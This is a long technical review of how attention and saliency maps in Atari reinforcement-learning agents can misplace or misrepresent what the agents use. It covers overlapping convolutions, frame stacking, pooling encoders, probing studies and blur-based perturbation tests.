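Overlap is a poor explanation for patches far from any object. Overlap can put the centre of a patch at most half a window, about 10 pixels, from the pixels that raised the cell's score. On S3TA's 160-pixel-wide screen, a patch that far off should still seem to belong to a nearby object. The attention in Atlantis and James Bond that Pham and Cangelosi call random probably has another cause, such as position queries, the memory or a head with nothing useful to attend to.

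A cleaner experiment would give S3TA non-overlapping convolutions and leave the rest of the agent unchanged. If its heads then marked the enemies at the same positions, overlap would be the likely cause of the earlier mismatch. Otherwise, the likely cause would be the memory or the queries.

### The cost in score

Pham and Cangelosi describe a trade-off between readable attention maps and good play. They trained four agents for 50 million frames each and report human-normalised scores. The table below swaps the paper's medians and means for the 57-game rows, because the column headings appear to be reversed there.

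| Agent | Games | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base agent | 57 | 139.8% | 922.4% |
| With attention, overlapping windows | 57 | 146.0% | 955.5% |
| IFE without the later encoder | 57 | 133.5% | 896.2% |
| IFE | 57 | 157.2% | 944.4% |
| S3TA | 6 | 1,513.4% | 1,796.6% |
| IFE | 6 | 1,549.7% | 1,969.8% |

The base agent's printed scores are a median of 922% and a mean of 140%. In Atari results the mean is usually much higher than the median, because a few games allow enormous scores. *IMPALA* (2018), which introduced the encoder that the base agent uses, reports a mean of 957.6% for agents trained on single games. *Rainbow* (2017) reports a median of 223%, so a median of 922%, about four times as high, would have been a remarkable result.

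The corrected median of 140% is somewhat low, given that Schmidt and Schmied got close to Rainbow's median with less training. But Pham and Cangelosi's 57 games may not be the usual 57. They used OpenAI Gym, as did Schmidt and Schmied, who left out Surround because Gym didn't offer it.

The six-game rows are correct. Mott and colleagues' published scores for Pong, Space Invaders, Boxing, Ms. Pac-Man, Defender and Breakout have a median of 1,513.9% and a mean of 1,796.8%. The IFE's median is 2% higher and its mean is 10% higher, and by Pham and Cangelosi's count it used a quarter as many training frames. Six games are too few to establish which agent is better.

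The 57-game results show little sign of a dilemma. The IFE's mean is 1% lower than that of the agent with overlapping windows before the attention layer, and its median is 8% higher. Without the later encoder, the mean is 3% and the median 4% below the base agent's. The paper doesn't report the spread between training runs, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Pham and Cangelosi attribute the lower scores without the later encoder to a loss of parameter sharing, the use of the same learned weights at many positions. This explanation is mistaken, because a convolution applies the same weights at every position whether or not its windows overlap. In the IFE's first layer, each output channel has 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 weights (plus perhaps a bias), and the network uses them at all 784 positions. Changing the stride to 1 would increase the number of positions but not the number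 of weights.

The first encoder's windows cut most objects into pieces, which could slow down learning. But removing the later encoder also removes several layers, and a shallower network might score lower even if all its windows overlapped. A fairer test of the dilemma would compare two networks of the same depth, one with overlap throughout and one with none.

### Whether dim cells still matter

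In the IFE, a low weight shortens a feature vector but doesn't remove it. Suppose one cell has a weight of 0.5 and the other 195 cells share the rest equally, so each has a weight of about 0.0026, roughly 1/200 of the first cell's. The features in each low-weight cell keep the same proportions, and the scaling loses almost no precision because computers store such numbers with a fixed number of significant digits.

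Later layers can amplify these features again, and they have to do some amplifying anyway because the average weight is only 1/196. If a convolution has no bias term, dividing its input by 200 also divides its output by 200, and the ReLU function that follows (which replaces negative values with zero) preserves this proportion. The layers after the encoder have separate weights for each position on the grid. They could therefore learn to multiply a faint signal from one fixed place, such as a counter at the bottom of the screen, by a large number, and the counter would then influence the action even though it looks dark in every map.

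A faint object next to a bright one is harder to recover because the convolutions amplify both by the same factor and max pooling keeps the larger value, usually from the bright cell.

This makes the dark parts of an IFE map less trustworthy than those of an S3TA map. S3TA sums the weighted vectors, so the faint ones blend together, whereas the IFE leaves each one in its own position. Mott and colleagues also tested S3TA with its low weights set to zero, which Pham and Cangelosi didn't do for the IFE. The test would be easy to run and would answer much of this objection if the scores held up.

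In *DeGuV*, Pham, Chi and colleagues (2025) took the problem more seriously than Pham had in earlier work. They trained simulated robot arms with a mask that multiplies the camera's pixels before any encoder processes them. A small network computes the mask from a depth image, which records how far away each point is. The network's last step limits values to between 0 and 1, so a pixel's weight can be exactly zero. They explain that this lets the mask eliminate pixels instead of only bringing their values close to zero.

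In an example from a lifting task, this mask left 16% of the picture visible, both in an easy test setting and in one with heavy changes to colours and textures. MaDi, an earlier masking method, left 76% visible in the easy setting and 54% in the other. Pham and colleagues also report a higher average return over four tasks (311 compared with MaDi's 200), so hiding most of the picture evidently didn't stop the robot from learning.

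The mask applies to pixels, so stretching a coarse grid can't displace it, and the colour of a fully masked pixel can't reach the agent. Some information about the hidden area can still get through, because the mask's outline depends on the depth image and is visible in the masked picture that the encoder receives. Atari games have no depth image, but the cut-off function doesn't need one. Replacing the IFE's softmax with this function would give a map in which black cells contribute nothing.

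## Stacked frames: one map for four moments

Even with the overlap between windows removed, the maps of the Interpretable Feature Extractor (IFE) still show bright patches trailing behind the ball in Pong and the cars in Enduro. Pham and Cangelosi attribute the trails to the frame stack. A moving object is in a different place in each of the four frames, and a single map has to cover all of them. Patches can therefore look displaced even when the program has drawn each one over exactly the pixels that feed its cell.

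### How time becomes distance

The first convolution merges the four frames. For one channel at one position, its result before the nonlinearity is

output = bias + C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + C₄,

where each C is the contribution of one frame. The next layer receives only the total, so a ball that contributes 3 through the oldest frame gives the same output as one that contributes 3 through the newest. Another channel may weight the frames differently, in which case the feature vector still encodes when the ball was there. The attention weight is one number per cell and can't. Most programs then draw it over the newest frame, as if it referred to the present.

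Suppose a ball moves sideways at 2 screen pixels per emulator frame (one image from the game, before any frames are skipped). The stacked frames are four emulator frames apart, and each screen pixel becomes 84/160 = 0.525 input pixels wide.

| Stacked frame | Screen pixels behind the newest ball | Input pixels behind | Cells behind on a 7 × 7 map | Cells behind on the IFE's 14 × 14 map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
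| Newest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second newest | 8 | 4.2 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Second oldest | 16 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Oldest | 24 | 12.6 | 1.05 | 2.1 |

The worst drawing error of a stretched DQN map is 12 pixels, and the oldest position is about that far from the newest. For a ball coming in from the edge of the screen, both errors are outwards, so they could add up to about 25 pixels.

A viewer can tell the drawing error from the stacking error by watching the game. The drawing error depends only on the cell, so it also affects objects that stand still. The stacking error grows with the object's speed, vanishes when the object stops, and changes sides when the ball bounces back.

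Coarse maps mostly hide the ball's trail. Near the middle of the picture, three neighbouring columns of the DQN grid have receptive fields that contain all four positions of the ball. The IFE's sharper map makes the trail visible because its cells are only 6 pixels wide. The four positions of a very small ball fall in three of these cells about nine times in ten, and otherwise in four.

The custom Pong game in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* has faster balls, which move 4 pixels sideways and 2 pixels vertically per frame on a picture that is already 84 × 84. Over four consecutive frames, a ball shifts by 12 columns and 6 rows. Skipping frames as in Atari would quadruple both distances.

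The pixel-wise maximum over two emulator frames adds a smaller smear. In the example, each frame of the stack also shows the ball a second time, 2 screen pixels further back, so the oldest trace is 26 screen pixels behind. A ball that moves further than its own width between emulator frames appears as two separate balls. A dark figure moving on a bright background shrinks instead, because a pixel stays dark only if it is dark in both frames.

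Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) still use these settings in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, taking the maximum over the last two of every four frames and stacking four of the results. For one stage of training on Montezuma's Revenge, they add a fifth frame from the moment of the last reward, which may be much older than the others. They don't draw attention maps, but if one were drawn for such an agent, a patch over the newest frame could refer to something in a different room.

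### Is a trail an error?

Pham and Cangelosi's explanation of the trails is almost certainly right for Pong. The IFE scores each cell using only that cell's pixels, so a cell behind the ball can be brighter than other cells on the same plain background only because of something in an older frame.

Their single-frame version, trained with A3C-LSTM, is a partial control because its map can't contain trails caused by frame stacking. But they don't report whether the trails are gone, and the learning algorithm also differs.

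The trail makes the map wrong as a record of where things are now, but the map may still be correct as a record of the evidence that reaches the later layers, because the ball's direction depends on its old positions. If the IFE's attention layer dimmed those positions, the second encoder would have to compute the direction from what remained.

Agents seem to need this kind of evidence. *Pixel to policy* (2023) reports that a Breakout agent was poor at sensing the ball's direction without frame stacking and improved with it. In *Motion Perception in Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Objects* (2019), agents given the difference between images matched or outperformed agents given a stack in every experiment. That difference contains both an object's old position and its new one.

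But a trail shows only that the attention layer gives weight to the ball's old positions. The layer may have learned to highlight anything that looks like a ball, in any frame. Agents in the custom Pong game kept giving weight to a second ball that never earned them a reward, and in separate trials they sometimes went after it. A trail behind the useful ball but not behind an equally visible and fast useless one would be better evidence that the agent uses motion.

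To compare free-lunch saliency maps with human gaze, Nikulin and colleagues pooled the fixations from all eight source images behind each input. If a player's eyes follow the ball in the example, the fixations spread over 26 screen pixels, and a map gets credit for marking any part of that path. This is fair to the agent, which received all eight images, but the scores don't show whether a map marks the ball's newest position or its oldest. Even at the recordings' top speed, the eight images took 0.65 seconds to play, long enough for the player to look at two or three different things.

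### An enemy missing from the newest frame

A saliency map can correctly highlight an empty part of the newest frame. *Reinforcement Learning with Attention that Works* (Manchin, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel, 2019) shows four successive frames of Ms. Pac-Man in which an enemy near the bottom of the maze is visible only in the second and third. In the fourth, the saliency map is bright where the enemy was last visible. Someone who saw only that frame would probably call the bright patch displaced or random.

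The enemy is missing because different enemies in Ms. Pac-Man blink in different frames, and the maximum of two images doesn't include them all. Manchin and colleagues didn't see this problem in the other nine games they tested. They also found cases in which an enemy disappeared for eight frames before touching the player's character. The stack holds only four frames, so by then neither the agent's input nor any map of it contained the enemy.

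They describe the bright patch as the first visualisation of temporal attention in reinforcement learning. Their agent uses self-attention, which lets every cell of a grid draw on every other cell, but this layer comes after the first convolution has merged the frames. The self-attention layer can favour a cell whose features encode an enemy from an earlier frame, but it has no separate weight for the frame itself.

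The location of the patch is also uncertain. Manchin and colleagues made the picture by applying a variant of Grad-CAM to the encoder's last grid and stretching the result over the newest frame, rather than by plotting the self-attention weights. With the standard encoder, this produces the same drawing errors of up to 12 pixels, and self-attention can bring in evidence from anywhere on the screen. Their interpretation is plausible, and they saw this behaviour only in agents with self-attention. Erasing the enemy from the second and third frames would test it, because the patch should disappear if they are right.

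### Separating the frames again

Tracing the connections back through the first convolution gives a separate map for each of the four frames. Yang and colleagues did this for Region-Sensitive Rainbow. Their gradients have the shape 4 × 84 × 84, one full map per frame, but they displayed only the last frame's map. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) describes an earlier method, from 2016, that also computed gradients for the whole stack.

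The other three binary masks would add little, since all four would be nearly the same square. The soft masks could differ, provided the program scaled all four by the same number. Scaling each separately would make a frame with hardly any influence look as important as the others.

Even then, a gradient measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed, which is different from how much the pixel contributed. Take a channel that detects motion with a weight of +1 for the newest frame and −1 for the oldest. If a ball on a black background is present only in the newest frame, it makes the entire contribution. The gradient nevertheless has the same size in both frames. Multiplying it by the pixel's value removes the oldest frame's share, because a black pixel has the value zero. (This works less well in games with bright backgrounds.)

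*Attention Trajectories* mainly uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. The total stays the same along the way, so it might seem easy to read off each frame's share. But the rule for the first layer divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the pixel values:

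share of pixel i = (weight of i)² / sum of (weight)² over the whole window and all four frames

In the motion example, the oldest frame would get half the relevance even though the ball isn't in it. These maps can help compare objects, which is their purpose in the paper, but they don't reliably show which frame mattered.

The paper repeats its main results with other saliency methods, one of which blurs only the newest frame and so doesn't measure the influence of the older ones. It also acknowledges that labelling objects may obscure relations such as distances and velocities. A ball's velocity isn't located in any single frame, so even a perfect map for each frame wouldn't fully solve this problem.

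A researcher could run a simpler check on agents that already have an attention layer by filling the stack with four copies of the newest frame and redrawing the map. Any patch that disappears depended on the older frames, or on the difference between them and the newest. This requires no training, though the agent may react oddly to a stack that shows no motion.

### Encoding each frame separately

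An agent could also avoid merging the frames. *Reinforcement Learning with Latent Flow* (2021) calls stacking the most common way to give an agent information about time, and proposes an alternative, Flare. Flare encodes each frame individually, computes the differences between successive encodings, and passes on both the encodings and the differences. An attention layer could produce a separate map for every frame if it were placed before the subtraction, which combines two moments in each value.

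Leaving out the differences seems to hurt performance. *Temporal Shift Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that Flare's developers also tried stacking the separate encodings alone, and that this did worse than stacking the raw images. They suspected that a convolutional network learns about motion from stacked raw frames, and that this information is lost when the frames are combined only after encoding. Merging the frames early may therefore help the agent play, even though it makes the attention map ambiguous.

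Stacking frames may also mix up separate features of the scene. *Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation* (2024) compares two versions of an agent called ALDA on a simulated walking robot, one that encodes each frame separately and one that encodes a stack of three. To see what each number in the encoding represents, the researchers varied it and looked at the decoded picture. In the stacked version, many of the numbers affected two or more aspects of the robot at once. The paper suggests that this version may represent change over time better but single images worse. The researchers compared the pictures by eye and for only one type of task, so this is only modest evidence about Atari encoders.

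### What memory changes

A recurrent agent can take one frame at a time and keep earlier information in a memory. The effect on the map depends on where the memory is. In DARQN and the single-frame IFE, the attention layer weights features from the current frame only, so the patches can't mark a ball's old positions. But the agent's decision also depends on stored information, which the map doesn't show. Manchin and colleagues similarly complain that the attention of earlier recurrent agents is difficult to visualise over time.

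Saliency maps of recurrent agents usually have the same gap as the blurring test on S3TA. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), for example, defines its maps as showing what information in the current frame the agent uses, given all the frames before it.

S3TA has a memory for each grid cell before the attention layer, so old evidence can remain in a cell and attract attention there. Nothing from before a stack's oldest frame can affect the features, but this memory has no fixed limit. At every step, it multiplies the stored value by a number between 0 and 1, the forget gate, and adds new information. With a gate of 0.9, about a fifth of the original value remains after fifteen steps, or one second of play. By then, the ball from the earlier example would be fifteen columns away on S3TA's twenty-column grid.

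The agent recomputes the gate at each step, so it may learn to erase the ball's trace as soon as the ball leaves the cell. Mott and colleagues don't report how long such traces last. Pasting an object into a single image and recording how long its cell stays bright would measure this directly.

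## Pooling encoders: what happens to position

The DQN encoder has no pooling layers and shrinks the picture only through the strides of its convolutions. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor, 2016) suggested that early game-playing agents lacked pooling because two screens can look nearly the same and still be many moves apart. Small details can also change what the agent should do. In Seaquest, a few pixels show whether the submarine is carrying a rescued diver. The agent refills its oxygen if it surfaces with a diver but loses a life if it surfaces without one.

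Zahavy and colleagues made the suggestion about pooling in one sentence and didn't test it. Later designers added pooling anyway, and their agents often played better. Either these encoders discard positions the agents don't need, or they keep the positions in a form an attention map can't show.

### A receptive field wider than the screen

The most common pooling encoder comes from IMPALA. It has three blocks, each with a padded 3 × 3 convolution, then 3 × 3 max pooling with a stride of 2, then four more padded 3 × 3 convolutions. Only the pooling shrinks the grid, from 84 pixels per side to 42, 21 and then 11 cells.

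Every window is 3 wide, so each layer widens the receptive field by twice the product of the earlier strides. In pixels:

| Block | First convolution | Max pooling | Four convolutions | Total added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 × 8 = 32 | 40 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 4 × 16 = 64 | 80 |

Adding the starting pixel gives 141 pixels. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure, about 220% of the width of its standard 64-pixel frames. For an 84-pixel Atari frame, it is 168%.

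No published agent described so far draws its attention map from this final grid. Such a map would have almost no displacement, because the centres of the receptive fields are 8 pixels apart and stretching 11 cells over 84 pixels puts each patch within 4 pixels of the right centre. However, the map would be extremely blurred. For 49 of the 121 cells, the receptive field contains the whole screen, and a pixel at least 13 pixels from every edge can influence all 121. A high weight on one of those 49 cells would mean only that something somewhere on the screen raised its score.

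In practice the evidence is probably closer. If all the weights were equal, the number of routes from a pixel to a cell would have a standard deviation of about 16 pixels along each axis, twice that of the DQN encoder. The real figure may be smaller, because the encoder has shortcuts that carry features past pairs of convolutions without widening the field. A bright patch would then usually refer to something within a few cells of it, though the map couldn't show which cell, or rule out something much further away. (The Interpretable Feature Extractor also pools, but only after applying its mask, so its map doesn't have this problem.)

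### What max pooling keeps

Suppose one channel responds to the ball with a value of 9 and is zero elsewhere. A max-pooling window outputs 9 whether it contains (9, 0, 0), (0, 9, 0) or (0, 0, 9).

IMPALA's windows overlap, which changes the result. Here are three of them on a strip of seven positions, numbered 0 to 6:

| Values on the strip | Window 0–2 | Window 2–4 | Window 4–6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
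| 0 9 0 0 0 0 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 9 0 0 0 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 0 0 0 9 0 0 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 0 9 5 0 0 0 0 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| 0 9 0 5 0 0 0 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

In the first three rows, a lone ball gives a different output at each position. The overlap that splits an object across cells also preserves its location, because later layers can compare neighbouring windows. This stops working when there is more than one response. In the last two rows, the weaker response moves from position 2 to position 3, but the output stays the same.

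Even then, the loss is certain only within that channel. Other channels in the convolution before the pooling may respond to the ball only when it is, for example, next to a wall or at the left of a gap.

### Better scores with less position

Global average pooling goes further and replaces each channel's whole grid with its mean. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) added it to the end of the IMPALA encoder. The idea came from a programming mistake that removed most of the layer after the encoder, but the agent still played well.

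Procgen is a set of 16 games with program-generated levels, so an agent can train on some levels and be tested on new ones. On the full range of levels, the largest Impoola encoder scored 17% higher than the IMPALA encoder and had 35% fewer parameters. Most of the reduction comes from the layer after the encoder. In a version with twice the usual number of channels, that layer has 1,048,832 parameters without the pool and 16,640 with it.

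The gains were largest in games where the player's character moves around the screen. In Coinrun and Ninja, where the view stays centred on the player, the unpooled encoder did better, especially early in training, but this advantage faded on harder levels. In Caveflyer, which also has a centred view, the unpooled encoder had no advantage. Trumpp and colleagues also tried averaging down to a 2 × 2 grid, which scored between the other two designs in games without a centred view.

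The Impoola paper measured sensitivity to position in Bigfish, a game in which a fish has to eat smaller fish, by moving all the fish together by up to 8 pixels while keeping the background still, and adding up the changes in the probabilities of the 15 actions. The probabilities changed substantially for the unpooled agent and much less for the Impoola agent. Global max pooling reduced the sensitivity less than average pooling did.

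This test, run on only one game, doesn't show that pooling removes position in general. Moving all the fish together leaves the distances between them unchanged, so a good player should usually make the same move. The pooled agent seems to ignore absolute position. But a cell with a 141-pixel receptive field can encode that a larger fish is just to the left of the player's, and this information survives averaging because it doesn't depend on which cell holds it.

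Narrow receptive fields may help explain why summing over the grid lowered most scores in the free-lunch experiment. A sum differs from an average only by a constant factor, but the standard encoder in that experiment had 36-pixel receptive fields, too narrow to relate a ball near the top of the screen to a paddle at the bottom.

One result counts against this explanation. Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that global average pooling also improved an agent with DQN's original encoder. Their agents used Rainbow rather than PPO, and by default the layer after the encoder was four times the usual width. Widening that layer tends to lower the scores of unpooled agents, so pooling may have helped mainly by reversing that drop.

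Their main experiments used the IMPALA encoder on 20 Atari games, with five training runs per game, and they confirmed the improvement on 60 games. They attribute the improvement to the connection between the encoder and the next layer. With 32 channels on an 11 × 11 grid, the encoder outputs 3,872 values, and connecting them to 512 units takes about two million weights. Pooling reduces this to 32 values and about 16,000 weights. On this account, pooling helps because the smaller connection is easier to train, and the loss of position is a side effect that the agents can tolerate.

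*Hadamax Encoding* (Kooi, Yang and François-Lavet, 2025) keeps the grid and shrinks it with max pooling. The encoder's convolutions use the same three window sizes as DQN's but move one pixel at a time. Each layer also multiplies the outputs of two parallel convolutions. This encoder raised the performance of PQN, a simplified relative of DQN, by 80% on 57 Atari games. When Kooi and colleagues removed one component at a time in shorter runs, going back from max pooling to strides reduced performance the most.

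A likely reason is that a convolution with a stride of 4 applies its filter only at every fourth pixel along each axis. The pooled version applies it at every pixel and keeps the best match in each 4 × 4 block, so it is less likely to miss a small bullet. However, the filter's output channel no longer records where in the block the bullet was.

The last pooling layer in Hadamax has 3 × 3 windows and a stride of 1, so it doesn't shrink the grid. Along one axis, it turns 0 0 9 0 0 into 0 9 9 9 0. In two dimensions, one strong response becomes a block of nine equal ones. An attention layer placed after it would receive an object split across nine cells, even if the object had been in one cell before pooling. The receptive field is also larger, at 59 pixels compared with DQN's 36.

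### Attention and the global pool

Global pooling reduces each channel to one value, leaving a grid with one cell. A softmax over one cell always gives it a weight of 1, so the attention map can't show position. Attention has to come before the pool or replace it. DARQN's soft attention is in effect a weighted global pool, and if all 49 weights were equal, it would be global average pooling.

A different kind of map is available when only a single linear layer follows the pool. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) shows that one can then apply this layer to each cell separately and average the results:

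output = W × (average of the feature vectors) + b = average over cells of (W × feature vector + b)

The equation gives each cell's exact share of the output, which an attention weight does not. But Impoola and the pooled Rainbow agents have nonlinear layers after the pool, so the equation doesn't hold for their actions. The paper also notes that the cells aren't independent, because their receptive fields overlap. With 141-pixel fields, even exact shares for the cells would give little information about the pixels.

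Sokar and Castro used Grad-CAM to map the attention of agents with and without pooling. They report that the unpooled agent, with its widened layer, focused on irrelevant background, while the pooled agent focused on the important regions. Part of this contrast could come from Grad-CAM itself, which gives each channel a single weight, the gradient of the output averaged over the grid. After global average pooling, the gradient is the same in every cell, so averaging it loses nothing.

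Without the pool, the gradient can differ from cell to cell. Suppose a channel marks the ball, and the estimated value of moving left rises by 1 if the ball is in the left half of the screen and falls by 1 if it is in the right half. The average gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM leaves the ball out of the map even though the agent depends on it. Comparing the maps with the effect of blurring parts of the screen would avoid this bias.

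In their resolution study, Trumpp and colleagues found that gradients for individual pixels were more concentrated on important objects at higher resolution. The best pooled agent also scored 28% higher than the best unpooled one, and higher resolution helped most in games with small or distant objects. However, a fixed field of 141 pixels covers less of the scene at 112 × 112 than at 64 × 64, which alone could account for some of the sharpening.

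### How channels can hold a position

That study also goes too far in describing global pooling as removing all coordinate information, because the network can move the information into the channels before the pool. Suppose one channel is 1 in the ball's cell and 0 elsewhere, and another contains the ball's column number in that cell and 0 elsewhere. With the ball in column 3 of an 11 × 11 grid, the averages are 1/121 and 3/121. Dividing the second by the first gives 3, the ball's column.

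Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, showed that a network can learn to preserve position through global average pooling. They placed small photographs on a black grid and trained an image network to identify the occupied square directly from the pooled output. It was right every time on grids of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 squares. When they trained a network with its channels randomly shuffled after the pool, accuracy fell to 79%, 38% and 21%. The first network therefore encoded position mostly in which channels were active.

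Padding at the edges can help the network distinguish left from right, as it may have done for the summed free-lunch agents. In the IMPALA encoder, every cell's receptive field extends past at least one edge of an Atari frame. But Islam and colleagues trained their network specifically to output locations. An agent trained for reward could also use padding to encode position, but it may not.

Pooling can also output positions directly. *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026), a paper on robot control, contrasts spatial softmax pooling with average and max pooling, which measure how strongly a feature is present. Spatial softmax turns each channel into weights over the grid and outputs the weighted average of the coordinates. It works well for one object per channel, but two equal objects produce a point halfway between them.

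### Reading positions with probes

Researchers test whether an encoder's features still contain position by training a probe, a small separate model that predicts, for example, the ball's column from those features. The encoder stays fixed, so the probe can use only information the features already contain.

In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) did this for 22 games with linear probes, taking the true positions from the console's memory. Their DQN-type encoders were enlarged for the full screen and returned 256 numbers per image. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of predictions that are right with the share of true cases found. The maximum score is 1.

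| Predicted quantity | Always guessing the commonest value | Untrained encoder | ST-DIM | Encoder trained on the answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position of small objects | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Position of the player's figure | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Other positions | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock and lives | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

The paper's own method, ST-DIM, trains an encoder without rewards by matching patches of successive images. Small objects such as balls and missiles were the hardest to locate for every encoder in the table, including the one trained on the correct answers. These are often the objects a viewer most wants to find in an attention map.

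Anand and colleagues also probed agents trained with PPO. The average F1 score was 0.27, lower than the 0.38 for an untrained encoder. In Pong it was 0.09, although the PPO agent that supplied the images scored 21, the maximum. An agent can hardly win every point without information about the ball, so the low probe score can't mean the information was missing. The probe had to pick one of 256 values, and an answer one pixel off counted as wrong. It also had to predict each coordinate separately, while a Pong player may need only the height of the ball relative to the paddle. The researchers call these results preliminary.

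*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) shows even more clearly that a failed probe is poor evidence that an encoder has lost the ball's position. The study probed two world models, networks that learn to predict a game's next images. It scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. In Breakout, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scored −1.31 on the raw pixels, even though the pixels contain that position.

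Successful probes are more informative. One of the models, IRIS, compresses each 64 × 64 image into a 4 × 4 grid.

| Quantity | IRIS, linear probe | IRIS, nonlinear probe | DIAMOND, linear probe | DIAMOND, nonlinear probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout, ball, horizontal | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Breakout, ball, vertical | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Pong, ball | 0.97 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

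If the ball were equally likely to be anywhere along an axis, knowing only which of the four columns it was in would give an R² of 1 − 1/16, or about 0.94. The Breakout scores are below that, so they don't show that IRIS retains position more precisely than the cell. The Pong scores are above it, so the features in that game probably encode where the ball is within a 16-pixel cell, which a drawing of the 4 × 4 grid can't show.

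Zhang also moved IRIS's internal state along the direction a probe had found for the ball. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation of 0.97. The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because larger shifts in a random direction would probably also change the predictions more, and the paper reports no such comparison.

Neither study compares an agent's features before and after a global pool. Running the same nonlinear probe on both sides of Impoola's pool would show directly how much position information the pool removes.

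### Blur and coordinate channels

The encoder in Krauss and Yairi's network for human Atari play is designed to keep positions more stable as the grid shrinks. It uses BlurPool, which averages neighbouring values with a fixed filter before discarding any of them. For example, an encoder might keep positions 0, 2, 4 and 6 of a strip that contains a single response of 8. Without blurring, a response at position 2 gives 0 8 0 0, and one at position 3 disappears. With filter weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the outputs are 0 4 0 0 and 0 2 2 0. Both total 4, and the balance between neighbours shows where the response was, but an object at position 3 now appears in two cells.

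Two such steps reduce a stack of four 84 × 84 frames to a 21 × 21 grid, so each cell stands for 4 × 4 pixels. To score the cells, the network adds coordinate channels (each cell's row and column) and global averages and maxima of the features. Four convolutions with gaps in their windows bring in information from further away. Identical patches can therefore get different weights in different places, unlike in the Interpretable Feature Extractor.

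The network learned to predict players' actions in Freeway, Ms. Pac-Man, Enduro, Seaquest, Space Invaders and River Raid while a mask hid most of the grid. For human players, reaching 97% of the best accuracy took 2% of the cells (roughly 9 of 441) in Freeway and Seaquest, and about 8% (roughly 34) in Enduro, the most of any game. For trained agents, the figure ranged from 2% to 11%. The accuracies are probably somewhat too high, because Krauss and Yairi split the recordings at random, so neighbouring moments from the same game could end up in both the training and the test data.

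A prediction may also depend on more than the visible cells. The network computes the mask from the full frame stack, so the mask's shape can carry information about the hidden cells, as in DeGuV. The map shows exactly which features get through, but the network may have selected them because of something elsewhere on the screen. The paper doesn't compare this design with versions that lack the blur or the coordinate channels, so it is unclear how much either contributes.

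## Testing attention and saliency maps by changing the picture

A bright patch beside an enemy may mark that enemy in the wrong place, or it may be unrelated to what the agent does next. Removing or moving the enemy might show which is true, but more maps won't. If the agent acts differently after the change, the enemy mattered, wherever the patch was.

### Blurring one spot at a time

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues blur a small area of the newest frame, run the network again and record how much its outputs change. They then repeat this across the screen. At each pixel,

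blurred frame = I × (1 − M) + A × M,

where I is the frame and A is a copy smoothed with a Gaussian filter. M is a mask that is strongest at the chosen spot and falls off in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The importance of the spot for the choice of action is

S = ½ × sum over actions of (output before − output after)²,

using the numbers that go into the final softmax. A second map uses half the squared change in the agent's estimate of future reward.

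The agents receive 80 × 80 images, and the program computes a score at every fifth pixel in each direction, which gives 16 × 16 scores and takes 256 extra runs of the network per frame. The blur also limits the map's sharpness. If the mask peaks at 1 and the outputs change in proportion to the pixels, a one-pixel object's score falls to half when the blur is centred about 4 pixels away. The object then appears as a patch roughly 8 pixels wide, or 17 columns of the original screen, which is coarser than the Interpretable Feature Extractor's 11 columns but much finer than the DQN encoder's 69.

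These maps avoid displacement because the researcher chooses which pixels to blur and assigns each score to the blurred spot, no matter how the encoder mixes positions. Enlarging the 16 × 16 scores could still shift the whole map by about two pixels. The score also reflects all the processing from pixel to output, so a spot can't look important if later layers ignore it.

Greydanus and colleagues checked the method on a case with a known answer. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, encoding the action an expert agent would choose, and trained agents to predict that action. Control agents got random hints. Both kinds played at or above the human level and looked alike in play, but in all three games the maps clearly showed that the agents with expert hints attended to the hints and the control agents did not.

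A dark area on a blur map is harder to interpret. Blurring plain black background leaves it unchanged, so its score is zero even if the agent's next action depends on whether a bullet appears there. A trip-wire like those in S3TA could therefore be bright on an attention map and dark on a blur map even when both maps are correct.

A saliency map can also be dark over something the agent already knows about. In Pong, a strong agent's map showed little besides the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues infer that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves against a predictable opponent. But, as with S3TA, blurring one frame leaves the agent's memory of the ball intact.

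### Testing the stories people tell about maps

A map can be in the right place and still suggest the wrong explanation. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen collected 46 claims that researchers had based on such maps, from 11 papers. Only three came with more direct experimental evidence. None of the nine claims based on attention maps did, and these include S3TA's trip-wires and the free-lunch agents' tunnels. (The fish inserted into S3TA's Seaquest isn't among the 46.)

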